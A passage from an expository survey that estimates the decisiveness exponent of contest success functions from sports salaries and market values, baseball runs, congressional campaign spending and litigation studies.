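A payroll includes players who are injured or on the bench. Jia (2006), in *An Empirical Study of Contest Success Functions*, measured the input to each NBA game more directly by multiplying each player's pay per minute by minutes played and adding up the results for each team. Using 29,066 games from the 1991–92 to 2003–04 seasons, he estimated r at 1.27. The implied standard error is 0.03, but it appears to be calculated as if every game were independent evidence, so the real uncertainty is larger.

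Jia also gave each team its own advantage weight. With the Atlanta Hawks set at 1, the Utah Jazz are at 2.18 and the Memphis Grizzlies at 0.62, so Utah would have odds of about 3.5 to 1 against Memphis if both had the same salaries on the court. These weights account for lasting differences in management and recruitment, which the payroll study does not control for. The two NBA exponents are still similar, and 1.27 is well within the range for the payroll estimate.

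Jia considered whether the salary cap and long contracts make pay a poor measure of talent. The NBA's cap has many exceptions, and all but two teams exceeded it in 2001–02, so he thought it barely distorted his measure. To check the effect of long contracts, he regressed players' salaries on their points, assists, rebounds and minutes per game. These explained about 46% of the variation in salaries, and only points had a clear positive effect. Jia took this as support for his measure, but the regression leaves more than half of the variation in pay unexplained.

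Using minutes played biases r downward when coaches rest their best players in games already decided. The 2006 version of the study includes even pre-season games and playoffs, whereas the version described in *Contest Functions* leaves out lopsided and late-season games. The probit form fitted best in the latter version.

He also estimated a difference form with a separate coefficient for each team. An extra $10,000 of salary on the court raised Cleveland's chance of winning by 0.3 percentage points and Memphis's by 2.9. Both teams averaged about $180,000 a game, so multiplying each team's coefficient by that amount gives converted exponents of about 0.25 and 2.3. Money is unlikely to help two teams in the same sport so differently, and the gap more likely reflects unmeasured changes in each team's quality.

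Inflation is another problem for the difference form. Atlanta's average salary on the court rose from about $92,000 a game in 1991–92 to $263,000 in 2003–04, so a gap of $10,000 meant much less by the end. The ratio form avoids this because a general rise in pay leaves the ratio unchanged. Peeters (2010), in *The shape of success*, compared the two forms in the four major American leagues and found that the ratio form fitted better.

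### Market values in European football

In football, about a quarter of matches end in a draw, so all three functions that Yildizparlak compared allow for draws. The market values of the line-ups come from Transfermarkt, a website that combines statistics with its members' opinions. The function that fitted best over all seven leagues gives the home team a chance of winning of

p₁ = [h x₁ˢ / (h x₁ˢ + x₂ˢ)]ᵈ

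and the away team a chance of

p₂ = [x₂ˢ / (h x₁ˢ + x₂ˢ)]ᵈ

Here x₁ and x₂ are the values of the two line-ups, h represents home advantage and s is what the study calls the return on talent. The chance of a draw is 1 minus the sum of the two teams' chances of winning, which is zero when d is 1 and positive when d is larger.

The study reports s, but s is not the same as r. Dividing one chance by the other gives the odds of a win against a loss:

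p₁/p₂ = hᵈ × (x₁/x₂)ˢᵈ

The exponent comparable with those from American sports is therefore s × d, and the home advantage weight is hᵈ.

| League | s | d | r = s × d | Home advantage weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England | 0.708 | 1.494 | 1.06 | 1.77 |
| Germany | 0.611 | 1.482 | 0.91 | 1.69 |
| Turkey | 0.595 | 1.484 | 0.88 | 1.83 |
| Italy | 0.560 | 1.544 | 0.86 | 2.06 |
| Spain | 0.486 | 1.426 | 0.69 | 1.85 |
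| Russia | 0.424 | 1.516 | 0.64 | 1.55 |
| France | 0.393 | 1.562 | 0.61 | 1.96 |

Talent matters most in England and least in France. On neutral ground, an English line-up worth twice as much as its opponent's would win 49% of matches, draw 27% and lose 24%. A French line-up with the same advantage would win 41%, draw 32% and lose 27%. Home advantage is greatest in Italy, where a team facing an equal opponent wins 47% of the time at home and 23% away.

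Yildizparlak reports how much a 1% increase in a team's value raises its chance of beating an equal opponent. The figures for away teams appear to be wrong in every league except England's. The formula for an away team is r × h/(1 + h), where r is the league's exponent and h is its home advantage (1.47 in England and 1.54 in France). This gives 0.63% for England, as reported, but only 0.37% for France, where the study reports 0.64%. The reported figures for the other five leagues are also too high. All six are close to what the formula gives with England's exponent, so the calculation probably used that exponent for every league. The figures for home teams are consistent with the home-team formula, and the error does not affect the exponents in the table.

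The choice of function makes little difference as long as the function fits well. Jia's function, which gives the opponent's effort more weight in each side's chance of winning, fits about equally well. It implies an r of about 1.05 for evenly matched English teams, almost the same as in the table. Both functions imply an r of about 0.75 for all the leagues together.

The third function, due to Pavlo Blavatskyy, gives 0.85 for England and 0.50 overall, but it fits the data much worse. It makes draws rarer as the teams' total talent rises, but in the data total talent has no clear effect on draws. Draws are less likely when the gap in talent between the teams is larger.

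Real Madrid and Barcelona have won almost every championship in Spain, even though the league's exponent r is below the middle of the table. Spain has the most unequal distribution of talent of the seven leagues, and a very large lead in talent gives a club a high chance of winning even when r is modest.

Market values have some advantages over wages, because they cover only the players in the line-up and change more often than contracts do. Yildizparlak gives the example of Riyad Mahrez, whom Leicester City bought for about £425,000 in 2014. His Transfermarkt valuation rose from about £1 million to £25.5 million by August 2016, and a wage agreed before that rise would have greatly understated his contribution. Wages can also overstate a player's contribution. Robin van Persie was the highest-paid player at the Turkish club Fenerbahçe, but his value fell from £12.75 million to £7.65 million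 after injuries and poor form.

The website's members may raise a player's value because his team has been winning. If they do, the team's success affects the input and the estimate of r is too high. Yildizparlak considers the problem small because the values normally change only two or three times a year and depend on individual performance. The exponent also measures the effect of market value rather than spending, and a club can increase the value of its line-up by training its players well, without buying anyone.

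### Runs and the Pythagorean formula

Baseball has a much older formula that links performance to wins. In 1980, the same year as Tullock's article, the baseball writer Bill James proposed that a team's share of wins in a season should be about

(runs scored)² / [(runs scored)² + (runs allowed)²]

Baseball's Pythagorean formula estimates the share of games a team will win as the square of its runs scored, divided by the sum of the squares of its runs scored and runs allowed. The name comes from the squares, which resemble those in Pythagoras' theorem. The formula is a Tullock function with r = 2 and runs as the input. A team that scores 800 runs and allows 700 should win 56.6% of its games, or about 92 out of 162.

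James found the exponent by trial and error. Boudreaux, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *Application of the Pythagorean Expected Wins Percentage and Cross-Validation Methods*, estimated it from 390 team-seasons, covering every MLB team from 2003 to 2015. They regressed the log of each team's odds of winning on the log of its ratio of runs scored to runs allowed and obtained 1.86, with a standard error of about 0.04. In earlier studies they cite, the best exponent for individual years was between 1.75 and 2.05. The formula is typically off by about four wins a season with an exponent of either 2 or 1.86.

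A different function, the "serial" form, reduced the error to 3.7 wins. In it, the lower-scoring team's share of wins is the ratio of the smaller run total to the larger, raised to the power 1.03 and then halved. To compare this exponent with r, it must be converted into the slope of the log-odds, which gives an r of about 2.1 for equal teams and 1.8 when one team scores 20% more than the other. Boudreaux and colleagues also fitted a difference form with a coefficient of 0.00254 per run. Multiplying this by the average of 729 runs a season gives 1.85. All three forms therefore give an r for runs close to 2.

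The exponent for payroll in the same league is 0.16, less than a tenth as large. The two figures are compatible because extra payroll buys few extra runs. If payroll affects wins only through runs, the chain rule for inputs gives an elasticity of the ratio of runs scored to runs allowed with respect to payroll of 0.161/1.859, or about 0.09. Doubling a team's payroll would then raise that ratio by about 6%. An average team would go from 729 runs scored and 729 allowed to roughly 751 and 707, and would win four or five more games a season. These figures are approximate because the conversion combines data from different years.

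### From one game to a season

A low exponent for a single game can become a much higher one over a season, because luck tends to even out. Suppose one of two otherwise equal baseball teams has twice the other's payroll. With r = 0.16, the richer team wins 52.8% of games. If the two played each other 162 times, it would win 85.5 games on average, 4.5 more than half, with a standard deviation from luck of about 6.4 games. If each game is independent and a coin toss settles a tied series, the richer team has about a 76% chance of winning the series.

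Odds of 76 to 24 are about 3.2 to 1. Since doubling payroll multiplies the odds of winning the series by 3.2, the whole-contest exponent is ln 3.2/ln 2, or about 1.7, which is ten times the exponent for one game.

For teams that are nearly equal, a simple rule gives the effect of playing n games:

whole-contest exponent ≈ 0.8 × √n × exponent for one game

The rule uses a square root because the stronger team's expected lead grows in proportion to n, while the typical effect of luck grows only with √n. The rule gives 1.6 for the baseball example. It is slightly less accurate for short series. A best-of-seven series multiplies the exponent by 2.2, compared with 2.1 under the rule, and a best-of-three series by 1.5.

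If two teams played each other for a full regular season, the rule would give an exponent of about 11 for the NBA (82 games), 5.3 for the NHL (82) and 2.1 for the NFL (16). Football's exponent is then only slightly higher than baseball's, even though its single-game estimate is four times as high. With an exponent of 11, a 10% lead in payroll would give an NBA team about a 74% chance of winning the series.

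Gonzalez-Eiras and colleagues argue that leagues can use season length to influence how much teams spend. When r for one game is low, a longer season makes talent count for more and gives teams a reason to hire better players. This may partly explain why baseball has the longest season, although they note that injuries also limit how often football teams can play.

The incentive doesn't keep growing for ever. In their two-team model, adding two games to a series of n increases the reward for hiring only if the stronger team's chance in each game is below

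½ × (1 + √(1/(n + 2)))

The limit is 79% for a single game but only 54% for a series of 161. Above 54%, the stronger team is already so likely to win the series that a little more talent makes less difference than before.

The baseball calculation assumes that the two teams are equal apart from payroll. Real teams also differ in ways that last all season, such as the quality of their coaches or how well they chose their players, and these differences do not average out over 162 games. In the records that Boudreaux and colleagues used, the standard deviation of wins was 11.1 a season, whereas luck alone would produce about 6.4. Lasting differences between teams must therefore have a standard deviation of about 9 wins, and payroll accounts for little of this variation.

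If one of two otherwise random teams has twice the other's payroll, the extra money is still worth about 4.5 wins in a 162-game series. But other lasting differences between the teams have a standard deviation of about 12 wins, and luck has a separate standard deviation of 6.4 wins. The richer team therefore wins the series only about 63% of the time, which implies a whole-contest exponent of roughly 0.75 instead of 1.7. The 0.75 exponent is the better guide for predicting the winner from the payrolls alone, while 1.7 applies when a team doubles its payroll against a rival it would otherwise match.

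## Elections: campaign money and the chance of winning

Members of the US House of Representatives who spend more on re-election tend to win a smaller share of the vote. *The Spending Game* (Erikson and Palfrey, 1993) found a correlation of about −0.37 between veteran incumbents' spending and their vote share in House races outside the South in the 1970s and 1980s. Most election studies report effects on vote share, not on the odds of winning, so most of the exponents below are converted from vote-share estimates.

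### The incumbent spending puzzle

In *The Effects of Campaign Spending in Congressional Elections* (1978), the political scientist Gary Jacobson analysed House and Senate races from 1972 and 1974 and was the first to show that challengers' spending seemed to affect the result much more than incumbents' spending. In later regressions of the same kind, incumbents' spending usually had a weak effect, often close to zero and sometimes negative.

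Jacobson's explanation was that voters already know the incumbent, so more advertising adds little, whereas a challenger has to buy recognition. If he is right, incumbents and challengers have different exponents. A spending limit would then protect incumbents, because it would take away the challenger's only means of catching up.

The other explanation is simultaneity. Incumbents raise the most money when a strong opponent threatens them, which makes their spending look less effective than it is. Challengers attract money when the incumbent looks weak, which makes their spending look more effective than it is.

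Erikson and Palfrey estimated both how expected votes affect spending and how spending affects votes. When a veteran incumbent's expected vote share rises by one standard deviation, the incumbent's spending falls by about 0.53 standard deviations. One standard deviation of extra spending raises the vote share by about 0.21 standard deviations. The fall in spending is large enough to hide the effect of spending on votes.

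They also doubted that incumbents' spending could be useless. Surveys show that most voters know little about their representative, and incumbents are on average better politicians than the amateurs who often run against them. If only challengers gained votes by spending, it would be hard to explain why incumbents raise so much, or why challengers don't outspend them. But voters know even less about challengers, so Jacobson's view may still be partly right.

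Jacobson defended that view in 1990 with a survey that interviewed the same voters twice during the 1986 campaign. Changes in their voting intentions over the last six weeks depended far more on the challenger's spending than on the incumbent's. Comparing each voter's two answers removes the effect of fixed loyalties, but a scandal during those six weeks could still have influenced both voters and donors.

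### Rematches, wealthy candidates and other designs

Studying rematches is one way to separate the effect of money from that of candidate quality. Levitt (1994), in *Using Repeat Challengers to Estimate the Effect of Campaign Spending*, compared House elections in which the same two candidates faced each other more than once. Anything that stays the same between the elections, such as a candidate's charm or the district's party loyalties, can't explain a change in the result. The estimated effect of challengers' spending was about a tenth of what earlier studies had found, and Levitt concluded that spending has an extremely small effect regardless of who spends the money.

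That estimate may be too low. A rematch study discards the differences in spending between different pairs of candidates, which make up most of the variation. Errors in the spending records then account for a larger share of what remains, which pulls the estimate towards zero. Candidates who lose and run again are also unusual, and some probably run again because the incumbent has become weaker.

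Gerber (1998), in *Estimating the Effect of Campaign Spending on Senate Election Outcomes*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion using instruments that affect a candidate's ability to raise money, such as personal wealth. An extra dollar was about equally effective for incumbents and challengers. In an average Senate election, the incumbent's spending advantage raised their vote share by 6% (presumably percentage points). The method requires that wealth aff
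ects votes only through spending. If rich candidates are also more likely to be well-known employers in the state or experienced public speakers, the method will overstate the effect of money.

Donald Green and Jonathan Krasno used House incumbents' spending in the previous election as an instrument for their current spending, and estimated that incumbents' money was almost as effective as challengers'. But an incumbent may have spent heavily last time because the opponent was unusually strong. If the next opponent is weaker, the incumbent's vote recovers, and the past spending appears to have won votes. When Erikson and Palfrey added the previous challenger's spending and experience to the regression, the estimated effect of incumbents' money fell sharply.

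Their own method needs no instrument, but it assumes that unmeasured influences on spending are unrelated to unmeasured influences on the vote, except through the expected result. It uses measured facts, such as the district's presidential vote, to estimate how strongly expected votes drive spending, then attributes the remaining correlation between spending and votes to the effect of spending. For veteran incumbents, multiplying spending by 2.7 (one unit on a natural log scale) added about 3.0 percentage points to the vote. The same increase by a challenger added about 0.5 points, which was not distinguishable from zero.

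This result reverses Jacobson's, but it depends on how well candidates can predict the vote. The calculation assumes that they foresee everything left out of the analyst's model, such as a challenger's talent, as clearly as they see the measured facts. If they foresee none of it, ordinary regression is correct and challengers' money matters more than incumbents'. If they foresee 64% of it, the two effects are equal, at 1.65 points each. Erikson and Palfrey could not directly estimate how much candidates foresee.

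In races without an incumbent, called open seats, neither candidate has the advantage of office, so a dollar should be worth about the same to both. For these races, Erikson and Palfrey regressed the Democratic vote share on the district's presidential vote, the year and the difference between the two candidates' log spending. Multiplying the Democrat's spending relative to the Republican's by 2.7 added about 4 points to the Democratic vote share. They treated this estimate as unbiased, but it may be somewhat too high, because donors can favour likely winners in open seats too.

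The published version, *Campaign Spending and Incumbency* (Erikson and Palfrey 1998), found that incumbents' spending matters even when simultaneity is modest. New spending becomes less effective as incumbents gain seniority, but the effects of past spending accumulate. *Equilibrium in Campaign Spending Games* (Erikson and Palfrey 2000) used a game-theoretic model to predict where simultaneity biases estimates most. In the model, a small change in a candidate's prospects hardly alters spending when the race is expected to be close, but alters it a lot when the race is moderately safe. Ordinary regressions should therefore be reliable in close races and less reliable as races become safer, and the data fit this prediction. In the 1993 paper, regressions limited to incumbents with an expected vote below 52% gave almost the same results as those using the instrument.

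### From vote share to victory

Converting an effect on votes into an exponent on victory also requires knowing how close the race is and how predictable the vote is.

Suppose that doubling spending moves a tied candidate from 50% of the expected vote to 51%. The ratio of the two candidates' votes rises from 1 to 51/49, so the exponent on vote share is

ln(51/49) / ln 2 ≈ 0.06

Now suppose that the actual vote share varies around the expected one in a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 points. An expected vote of 51% is 0.2 standard deviations above the winning line, which gives a 58% chance of victory. The exponent on victory is

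ln(0.579/0.421) / ln 2 ≈ 0.46

The same money has an exponent eight times as high for victory as for votes. In a close race the general rule is

exponent on victory ≈ (40/σ) × exponent on vote share

where σ is the standard deviation in percentage points. At σ = 2, victory would have an exponent about 20 times as high as votes.

A candidate in a safe seat is already likely to win. *Incumbency Advantage in an Electoral Contest* (Cole, 2018) reports that incumbency is typically worth around 8 points of vote share in federal elections, which would raise the expected vote in a tied seat from 50% to 58%. In the table, σ stays at 5 and doubling spending is assumed always to add one point.

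| Expected vote | Chance of winning | Chance after doubling spending | Exponent on vote share | Exponent on victory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.0% | 57.9% | 0.06 | 0.46 |
| 58% | 94.5% | 96.4% | 0.06 | 0.64 |
| 65% | 99.87% | 99.93% | 0.06 | 0.98 |

The exponent on victory rises as the seat becomes safer, even though extra money adds less to the chance of winning. At an expected vote of 65%, doubling spending nearly halves a risk of defeat that was only about one in 740. The rise in the exponent depends on the thin tails of the normal distribution. With a logistic distribution and the same standard deviation, the exponent would be about 0.52 in every row. Hardly any data could show which distribution is right, because incumbents in such safe seats rarely lose.

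The challenger in the 58% seat has a 5.5% chance of winning, and doubling the campaign budget would raise that to 8.1%. To make the race even, the challenger would need eight more points, which would take eight doublings of spending, or 256 times the original budget.

The same conversion gives exponents for Erikson and Palfrey's estimates. The table lists them for a tied race at two values of σ: the 5 points used above, and the 13 points that, in the 1993 paper, best explained how candidates chose their spending.

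| Estimate from House races | Extra vote from doubling spending | Exponent on vote share | Exponent on victory, σ = 5 | Exponent on victory, σ = 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open seats | 2.8 points | 0.16 | 1.3 | 0.49 |
| Veteran incumbents, if candidates foresee the vote fully | 2.1 points | 0.12 | 0.97 | 0.37 |
| Incumbents and challengers, if their money is equally effective | 1.1 points | 0.07 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
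| Challengers, if candidates foresee the vote fully | 0.3 points | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.06 |

The choice of σ matters as much as the choice of study. A value of 13 seems too high for a House race, because a candidate with an expected vote of 65% would then lose about one time in eight. Erikson and Palfrey inferred this value from spending, but incumbents in safe seats may spend to scare off future challengers, or simply because they have more money than they need. Treating all of this spending as a response to uncertainty will make σ too large and the exponent on victory too small.

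In *Advertising Competition in Presidential Elections*, Gordon and Hartmann (2016) similarly treated a candidate's willingness to advertise in states that ended with large margins as evidence that the candidate had been unsure of the result there. Their estimates of uncertainty could be too high for the same reason.

Gerber's result implies higher exponents, but calculating them requires the average spending ratio. If incumbents outspent challengers by 3 to 1 and the extra money raised their vote share from 50% to 56%, the exponent on victory would be about 1.9 with σ = 5 and 0.7 with σ = 13. At a ratio of 2 to 1, the exponents would be about 2.9 and 1.1, respectively. As a rough comparison for Levitt, a tenth of the open-seat effect would give an exponent of about 0.13 with σ = 5.

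### Estimating the success function directly

A contest model can use who won each race instead of vote shares. Shakhgildyan applied her method, which doesn't assume a particular shape for the success function, to 6,562 House races between an incumbent and a challenger from 1972 to 2016. Incumbents won 93.9% of them. In 2016 dollars, incumbents spent about $1.06 million on average and challengers about $400,000.

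She estimated that an incumbent who spends the same as the challenger wins 85% of the time. The chance rises to 88% if the incumbent spends twice as much as the challenger, 94% at four times as much and 98% at six times. The odds at equal spending, 5.7 to 1, are the incumbents' average advantage weight. The slope of the log-odds gives a converted exponent of about 0.37 between equal and double spending, and about 1.1 between double and quadruple spending.

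A Tullock function that matched her estimates at equal and quadruple spending would have r = 0.73. It would give an incumbent who spends twice as much as the challenger a 90% chance of winning, two points above her estimate. The two curves differ more in the risk of defeat at large spending ratios. When the incumbent spends seven times as much as the challenger, that risk is 4% on the Tullock curve and rounds to zero in her estimate.

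The steeper slope at high ratios may have little to do with money. Erikson and Palfrey found that challengers spend nearly as much as incumbents in close races, but that challengers' spending falls much more than incumbents' when the incumbent looks safe. Most incumbents with seven times as much money as their opponents would therefore have won anyway. Shakhgildyan assumes that popularity is unrelated to spending, so her model attributes these easy victories to the spending ratio. She also dropped one race as an outlier because the incumbent lost despite spending more than 20 times as much as the challenger. The converted exponents are therefore probably too high, especially the one for large spending leads.

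She also estimates that, at equal spending, incumbents would have won 87% of races in the 1970s but only 79% from 2002 to 2016, so their advantage weight fell from about 6.9 to 3.7. They won about 93% of their races in both periods. Her estimates suggest that money made up for the loss of other advantages, but the same numbers could also arise if weak challengers found it harder to raise money in the later period.

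Huang and He studied House elections with a more restrictive model. They kept the Tullock form but allowed one side to have an advantage. Each candidate knows their own burden of raising money but not their opponent's. This burden can include time and promises to donors as well as dollars.

The candidates' choices reveal their costs through the same stopping rule as in other structural estimates. If winning is worth 1 and each dollar costs the candidate c, the rule is

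c = r × E[p(1 − p)] / x

Here x and p are the candidate's spending and chance of winning, and E is the average over the opponent's possible spending levels. Suppose r = 0.5 and an incumbent spends $1 million without knowing how well funded the challenger will be. The incumbent has a 90% chance of beating a poorly funded challenger and a 60% chance of beating a well-funded one, and thinks each equally likely. The average of p(1 − p) is 0.165, so another $100,000 would add about 0.8 percentage points to the incumbent's chance of winning. If the incumbent stops at $1 million, raising that extra $100,000 must cost about 0.8% of the value of the seat.

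An analyst who knows r and the advantage weight can do this calculation for every candidate to get the full distribution of costs. Huang and He also developed a simpler version that accounts for each race's characteristics, and used the model to simulate term limits and campaign finance reforms.

Separating the cost of money from the advantage weight matters for policy because a law can change how much candidates spend but cannot easily change their reputations. The weight combines several things. *Estimating Candidate Valence* (Kawai and Sunada, 2022) estimated the appeal of House candidates apart from their spending, allowing for the fact that strong candidates choose when to run. Incumbents' greater appeal was worth about 9.2 percentage points of vote share against the challengers they faced. Candidates for open seats were about 5.3 points more appealing than those who ran against incumbents,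 so a large part of the incumbents' advantage may come from facing weak opponents.

### Outside groups and presidential advertising

Since 2010, court rulings have allowed groups independent of the candidates to raise and spend unlimited amounts on American elections. Kenkel and Meisels (2023), in *Competition and Free-Riding in Electoral Campaigns with Outside Spending*, collected data on 2,276 House races from 2004 to 2020. Parties and outside groups spent about $1.9 billion on these races, while the candidates themselves spent $1.2 billion on advertising. Counting only the candidates' money can therefore give the wrong answer about which side spent more.

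Their model gives the Democrat a chance of winning of

p = B(1 + S₁) / [B(1 + S₁) + (1 + S₂)]

where B is the Democrat's advantage weight and S₁ and S₂ are the amounts spent on each side, adjusted for effectiveness. This is a Tullock function with r set to 1, not estimated. The added 1 gives a candidate with no money some chance of winning, and it also makes the exponent on actual spending lower than 1. When a side's adjusted spending is 1, a 1% increase in that spending improves its odds by only 0.5%.

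The estimates of how effective the money was are imprecise. For Republican groups in 2004, the 95% range runs from practically no effect to one so large that spending $1 million would have an exponent of about 0.9. Most House races are not close, and the estimates use only which side won, so the results provide little information about the effect of spending. The incumbency estimates are much more precise. Compared with an open seat in a similar district, a Democratic incumbent multiplies the Democrat's odds of winning by about 32, and a Republican incumbent multiplies the Republican's by about 12.

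Kenkel and Meisels then simulated the same races without outside spending. In 171 races, the model favoured a candidate who had lost, but these changes largely cancelled out between the parties. The share of seats where Democrats were ahead differed from the share they had won by only 1.3 percentage points, and the paper's figures conflict about which party would gain. The figure of 171 overstates how many results outside money changed, because it comes from comparing predicted favourites with actual winners and so includes ordinary upsets.

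To win a US presidential election, a candidate must win enough separate state contests. Gordon and Hartmann modelled television advertising in the 2000 and 2004 elections, when candidates concentrated their money on a few closely divided states. They then simulated both elections under a national popular vote. In the simulation, advertising rose by 13% for 2000, when the popular vote was almost tied, and fell by 54% for 2004, when the margin was about 2.5 points. Advertising was worth paying for only where the extra votes might change the winner.

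### Does money matter?

The case that money hardly matters rests mainly on Levitt's study of rematches and on the small effect of each extra dollar, but a small effect per dollar is compatible with a moderate exponent. If multiplying spending by 2.7 adds 1.65 points, an extra $100,000 adds about 1.1 points for a campaign that has already spent $100,000, but only 0.16 points for one that has spent $1 million. Large modern campaigns can therefore gain little from the last dollar and still depend heavily on their total budgets.

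A second reply is that matched spending cancels out, however decisive money is. In Shakhgildyan's simulation of public funding, challengers could raise money as easily as incumbents. Challengers' average spending rose from $400,000 to $1.05 million, but incumbents raised theirs in response, from $1.06 million to $1.85 million. Total spending doubled, and incumbents still won 89.9% of races, down from 93.9%. A limit that forced both sides to spend the same reduced incumbents' win rate to 85.1%.

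The effect of money is easier to see when only one side spends. Erikson and Palfrey calculated what would have happened in open seats if one party's candidates had spent no more than $5,000 each. Most of those candidates would have lost, and nearly all would have received less than their party's normal vote in the district.

If opposing candidates' spending cancels out, total spending may be unrelated to election results. That cannot explain Levitt's low estimate, because a regression that accounts for both candidates' spending should still show the effect of outspending an opponent. The estimate is low either because money has little effect or because comparing rematches leaves too little reliable variation in spending to measure the effect.

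At the other extreme, Ferguson, Jorgensen and Chen (2016), in *How Money Drives US Congressional Elections*, found a nearly linear relationship between money and major-party votes in House and Senate elections from 1980 to 2014. Donors who back likely winners could produce the same pattern. Ferguson and colleagues tried to rule this out with a statistical model that infers a hidden instrument from patterns in the data. This avoids having to find an observed instrument, but it depends on assumptions about unobserved variables.

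Money also explains only part of why incumbents win. Erikson and Palfrey found that incumbents typically spent about 2.7 times as much as challengers. If both sides' money is equally effective, that spending lead is worth about two points of vote share, out of a total incumbency advantage of about seven. Much of the extra spending is in safe seats, where it rarely changes the winner.

For an evenly matched House race, a reasonable central estimate of the exponent on victory is about 0.5. It matches the case in which both sides' money is equally effective and σ is 5, and it is close to Shakhgildyan's slope for modest spending leads. Levitt's results suggest a figure nearer 0.1, while the open-seat estimate is 1.3. At 0.5, a candidate who outspends an equal opponent by 2 to 1 has about a 59% chance of winning. But a challenger facing odds of 5.7 to 1 against would have to outspend the incumbent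 by more than 30 to 1 to make the race even.

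## Litigation: legal spending and the merits of the case

The advantage weight covers things like incumbency and personal appeal in an election, but in a lawsuit it mainly covers the merits, meaning how strongly the facts and the law favour each side. Courts are supposed to decide on the merits, and r determines how far a richer litigant can make up for a weaker case by spending more.

### Merits against money

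Suppose a small firm sues a large one. The merits favour the small firm by 3 to 1, giving it an advantage weight of 3, but the large firm spends three times as much on lawyers and expert witnesses.

| r | Small firm's chance with equal spending | Its chance when outspent 3 to 1 | Spending lead the large firm needs for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 63% | 9 to 1 |
| 1 | 75% | 50% | 3 to 1 |
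| 2 | 75% | 25% | 1.7 to 1 |

At r = 1 the money exactly cancels the merits, and at r = 2 the side with the worse case becomes the favourite.

Hirshleifer and Osborne (2001), in *Truth, Effort, and the Legal Battle*, proposed a litigation success function in which the outcome depends on the defendant's true fault and both sides' efforts. They consider an outcome just if the plaintiff's success matches the defendant's degree of fault. Both whether the outcome is just and how much the parties spend depend on how decisive effort is relative to fault.

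Unequal spending can come from unequal stakes. In a Tullock contest with r of 1 or less, two sides with equal stakes spend the same amount, however strong their cases are, so the odds depend only on the merits. But if losing would cost the large firm three times what the small firm stands to gain, perhaps because other customers would bring the same claim, the large firm will spend three times as much.

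### How a judge can produce a Tullock function

Stergios Skaperdas and Samarth Vaidya offered an explanation in 2009 for why a trial might follow Tullock's formula, even though judges don't knowingly decide cases by lottery. In their model, which Jia and colleagues describe in their survey, each side spends money to gather evidence, and a dollar buys more evidence for the side that is telling the truth. The judge starts with prior odds that the defendant is liable and multiplies them by the ratio of the plaintiff's evidence to the defendant's. If evidence is proportional to spending, the judge's final odds follow a Tullock function with r = 1.

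The judge then has to turn those odds into a verdict, and might find against the defendant only if the probability of liability exceeds a threshold, such as 90%. If both sides know the threshold and the judge's prior, they can work out exactly how much evidence wins, and the contest becomes an all-pay auction with a head start for one side. If they know the threshold but think every prior from 0 to 100% equally likely, their chances of winning again follow the Tullock function. The outcome is random to them only because they don't know the judge's prior. With equal evidence, a 90% threshold gives the plaintiff a one-in-ten chance, so the standard of proof acts as an advantage weight of 9 for the defendant.

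The result depends on how money produces evidence. If spending raises the chance of finding one decisive document of fixed value, the same reasoning leads to a difference form.

The model also makes r, the exponent on spending, harder to interpret. If the judge reacts to the square of the evidence ratio, r doubles, but the advantage of telling the truth is also squared. If the truthful side gets three times as much evidence per dollar, its opponent still needs to spend three times as much to have an even chance of winning. A high r is therefore bad for justice only if the merits do not become more decisive along with spending.

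### No direct estimate

A search found no studies that estimate r from what each side spent on a lawsuit and who won. The survey by Jia and colleagues has no estimate for litigation either. The data would be hard to collect, since legal bills are usually private and an outsider can rarely measure the merits of a case.

The exponents in theoretical papers on litigation are assumed rather than measured. *The interaction of emotions and cost-shifting rules in civil litigation* (2022) observes that existing models tend to assume a specific form for the success function. Jia and colleagues note that theorists often keep the exponent at 1 or below for a technical reason, to ensure that the model has an equilibrium in which nobody randomises, so this limit does not reflect how courts behave.

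A structural estimate from legal spending could be wrong if it misjudged how much the parties valued winning. The 2022 article repeats an American judge's story about a husband who spent millions of dollars in a divorce to keep his wife from getting a painting that sold for less than half a million. If he and his wife had each spent $2 million, an analyst who valued the prize at $500,000 would calculate r = 16, even though the real reason for the spending was spite.

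### Having a lawyer at all

Most of the indirect evidence comes from comparing parties who had a lawyer with parties who did not. *Lawyers as Agents of the Devil in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Ashenfelter, Bloom and Dahl, 2013) covers 814 pay disputes between New Jersey towns and their public safety workers, mainly police officers, from 1978 to 1995. Each side proposed a pay rise, and an arbitrator had to choose one of the two offers. Employers won 41% of cases when neither side had a lawyer, 71% when only the employer had one, 19% when only the union did, and 45% when both did.

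Hiring a lawyer multiplied an employer's odds of winning by about 3.5 and a union's by about 3.0, whether or not the other side had one. The Tullock function has this property, because each side's effort multiplies the odds by its own factor. Given only the other three win rates, it predicts that employers should win 45% of cases when both sides have lawyers, which matches the actual rate. An additive model, which adds and subtracts percentage points, predicts 49%, but the samples are too small to rule that model out.

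A study of 755 disputes over dismissals, which Ashenfelter and colleagues reproduce, shows nearly the same pattern. Their figures from court-ordered arbitration in Pittsburgh do not fit it. When both sides had lawyers, plaintiffs there received 65% of what they claimed, while the same calculation predicts 49%. However, these figures are shares of a claim, not rates of victory.

None of these comparisons is randomized. Lawyers may turn down weak cases, and people who hire a lawyer may be better organised in other ways. Ashenfelter and colleagues think case selection matters less in pay disputes, where a lawyer can improve a weak case by persuading the client to make a more reasonable offer. When they held both sides' offers constant, having a lawyer still changed the chance of winning by about 25 percentage points.

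Greiner and Pattanayak (2012), by contrast, reviewed dozens of such comparisons in *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance* and judged almost all of them worthless as evidence on how much lawyers matter. In their own trial, they randomly offered help from a law school clinic to some of 207 people in Massachusetts with appeals over unemployment benefits. People offered help won 76% of the time, compared with 72% for the rest. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −6 to +16 percentage points.

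The effect of the offer understates the effect of having a lawyer, because about 39% of people who received no offer found representation elsewhere, while more than 90% of those who received one were represented. Adjusting for this roughly doubles the estimate to 9 points, with a range from about −12 to +31. Greiner and Pattanayak drew no firm conclusion about the effect of using a lawyer. Lawyers may also have little to do in this setting, because the judges question witnesses themselves and some ignored written arguments until they had drafted a decision. The clinic's students sometimes avoided contacting the employer in case a reminder of the appeal prompted it to bring its own lawyer, which would also have shrunk the measured effect.

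Lawyers have had larger effects in eviction cases. In *Legal Assistance for Evictions* (2024), Caspi and Rafkin randomly offered lawyers to 307 tenants in Memphis, where 91% of landlords have a lawyer and 5% of tenants do. Within 180 days, courts had ruled against 61% of the tenants in the control group. Having a lawyer lowered that share by 22.5 percentage points.

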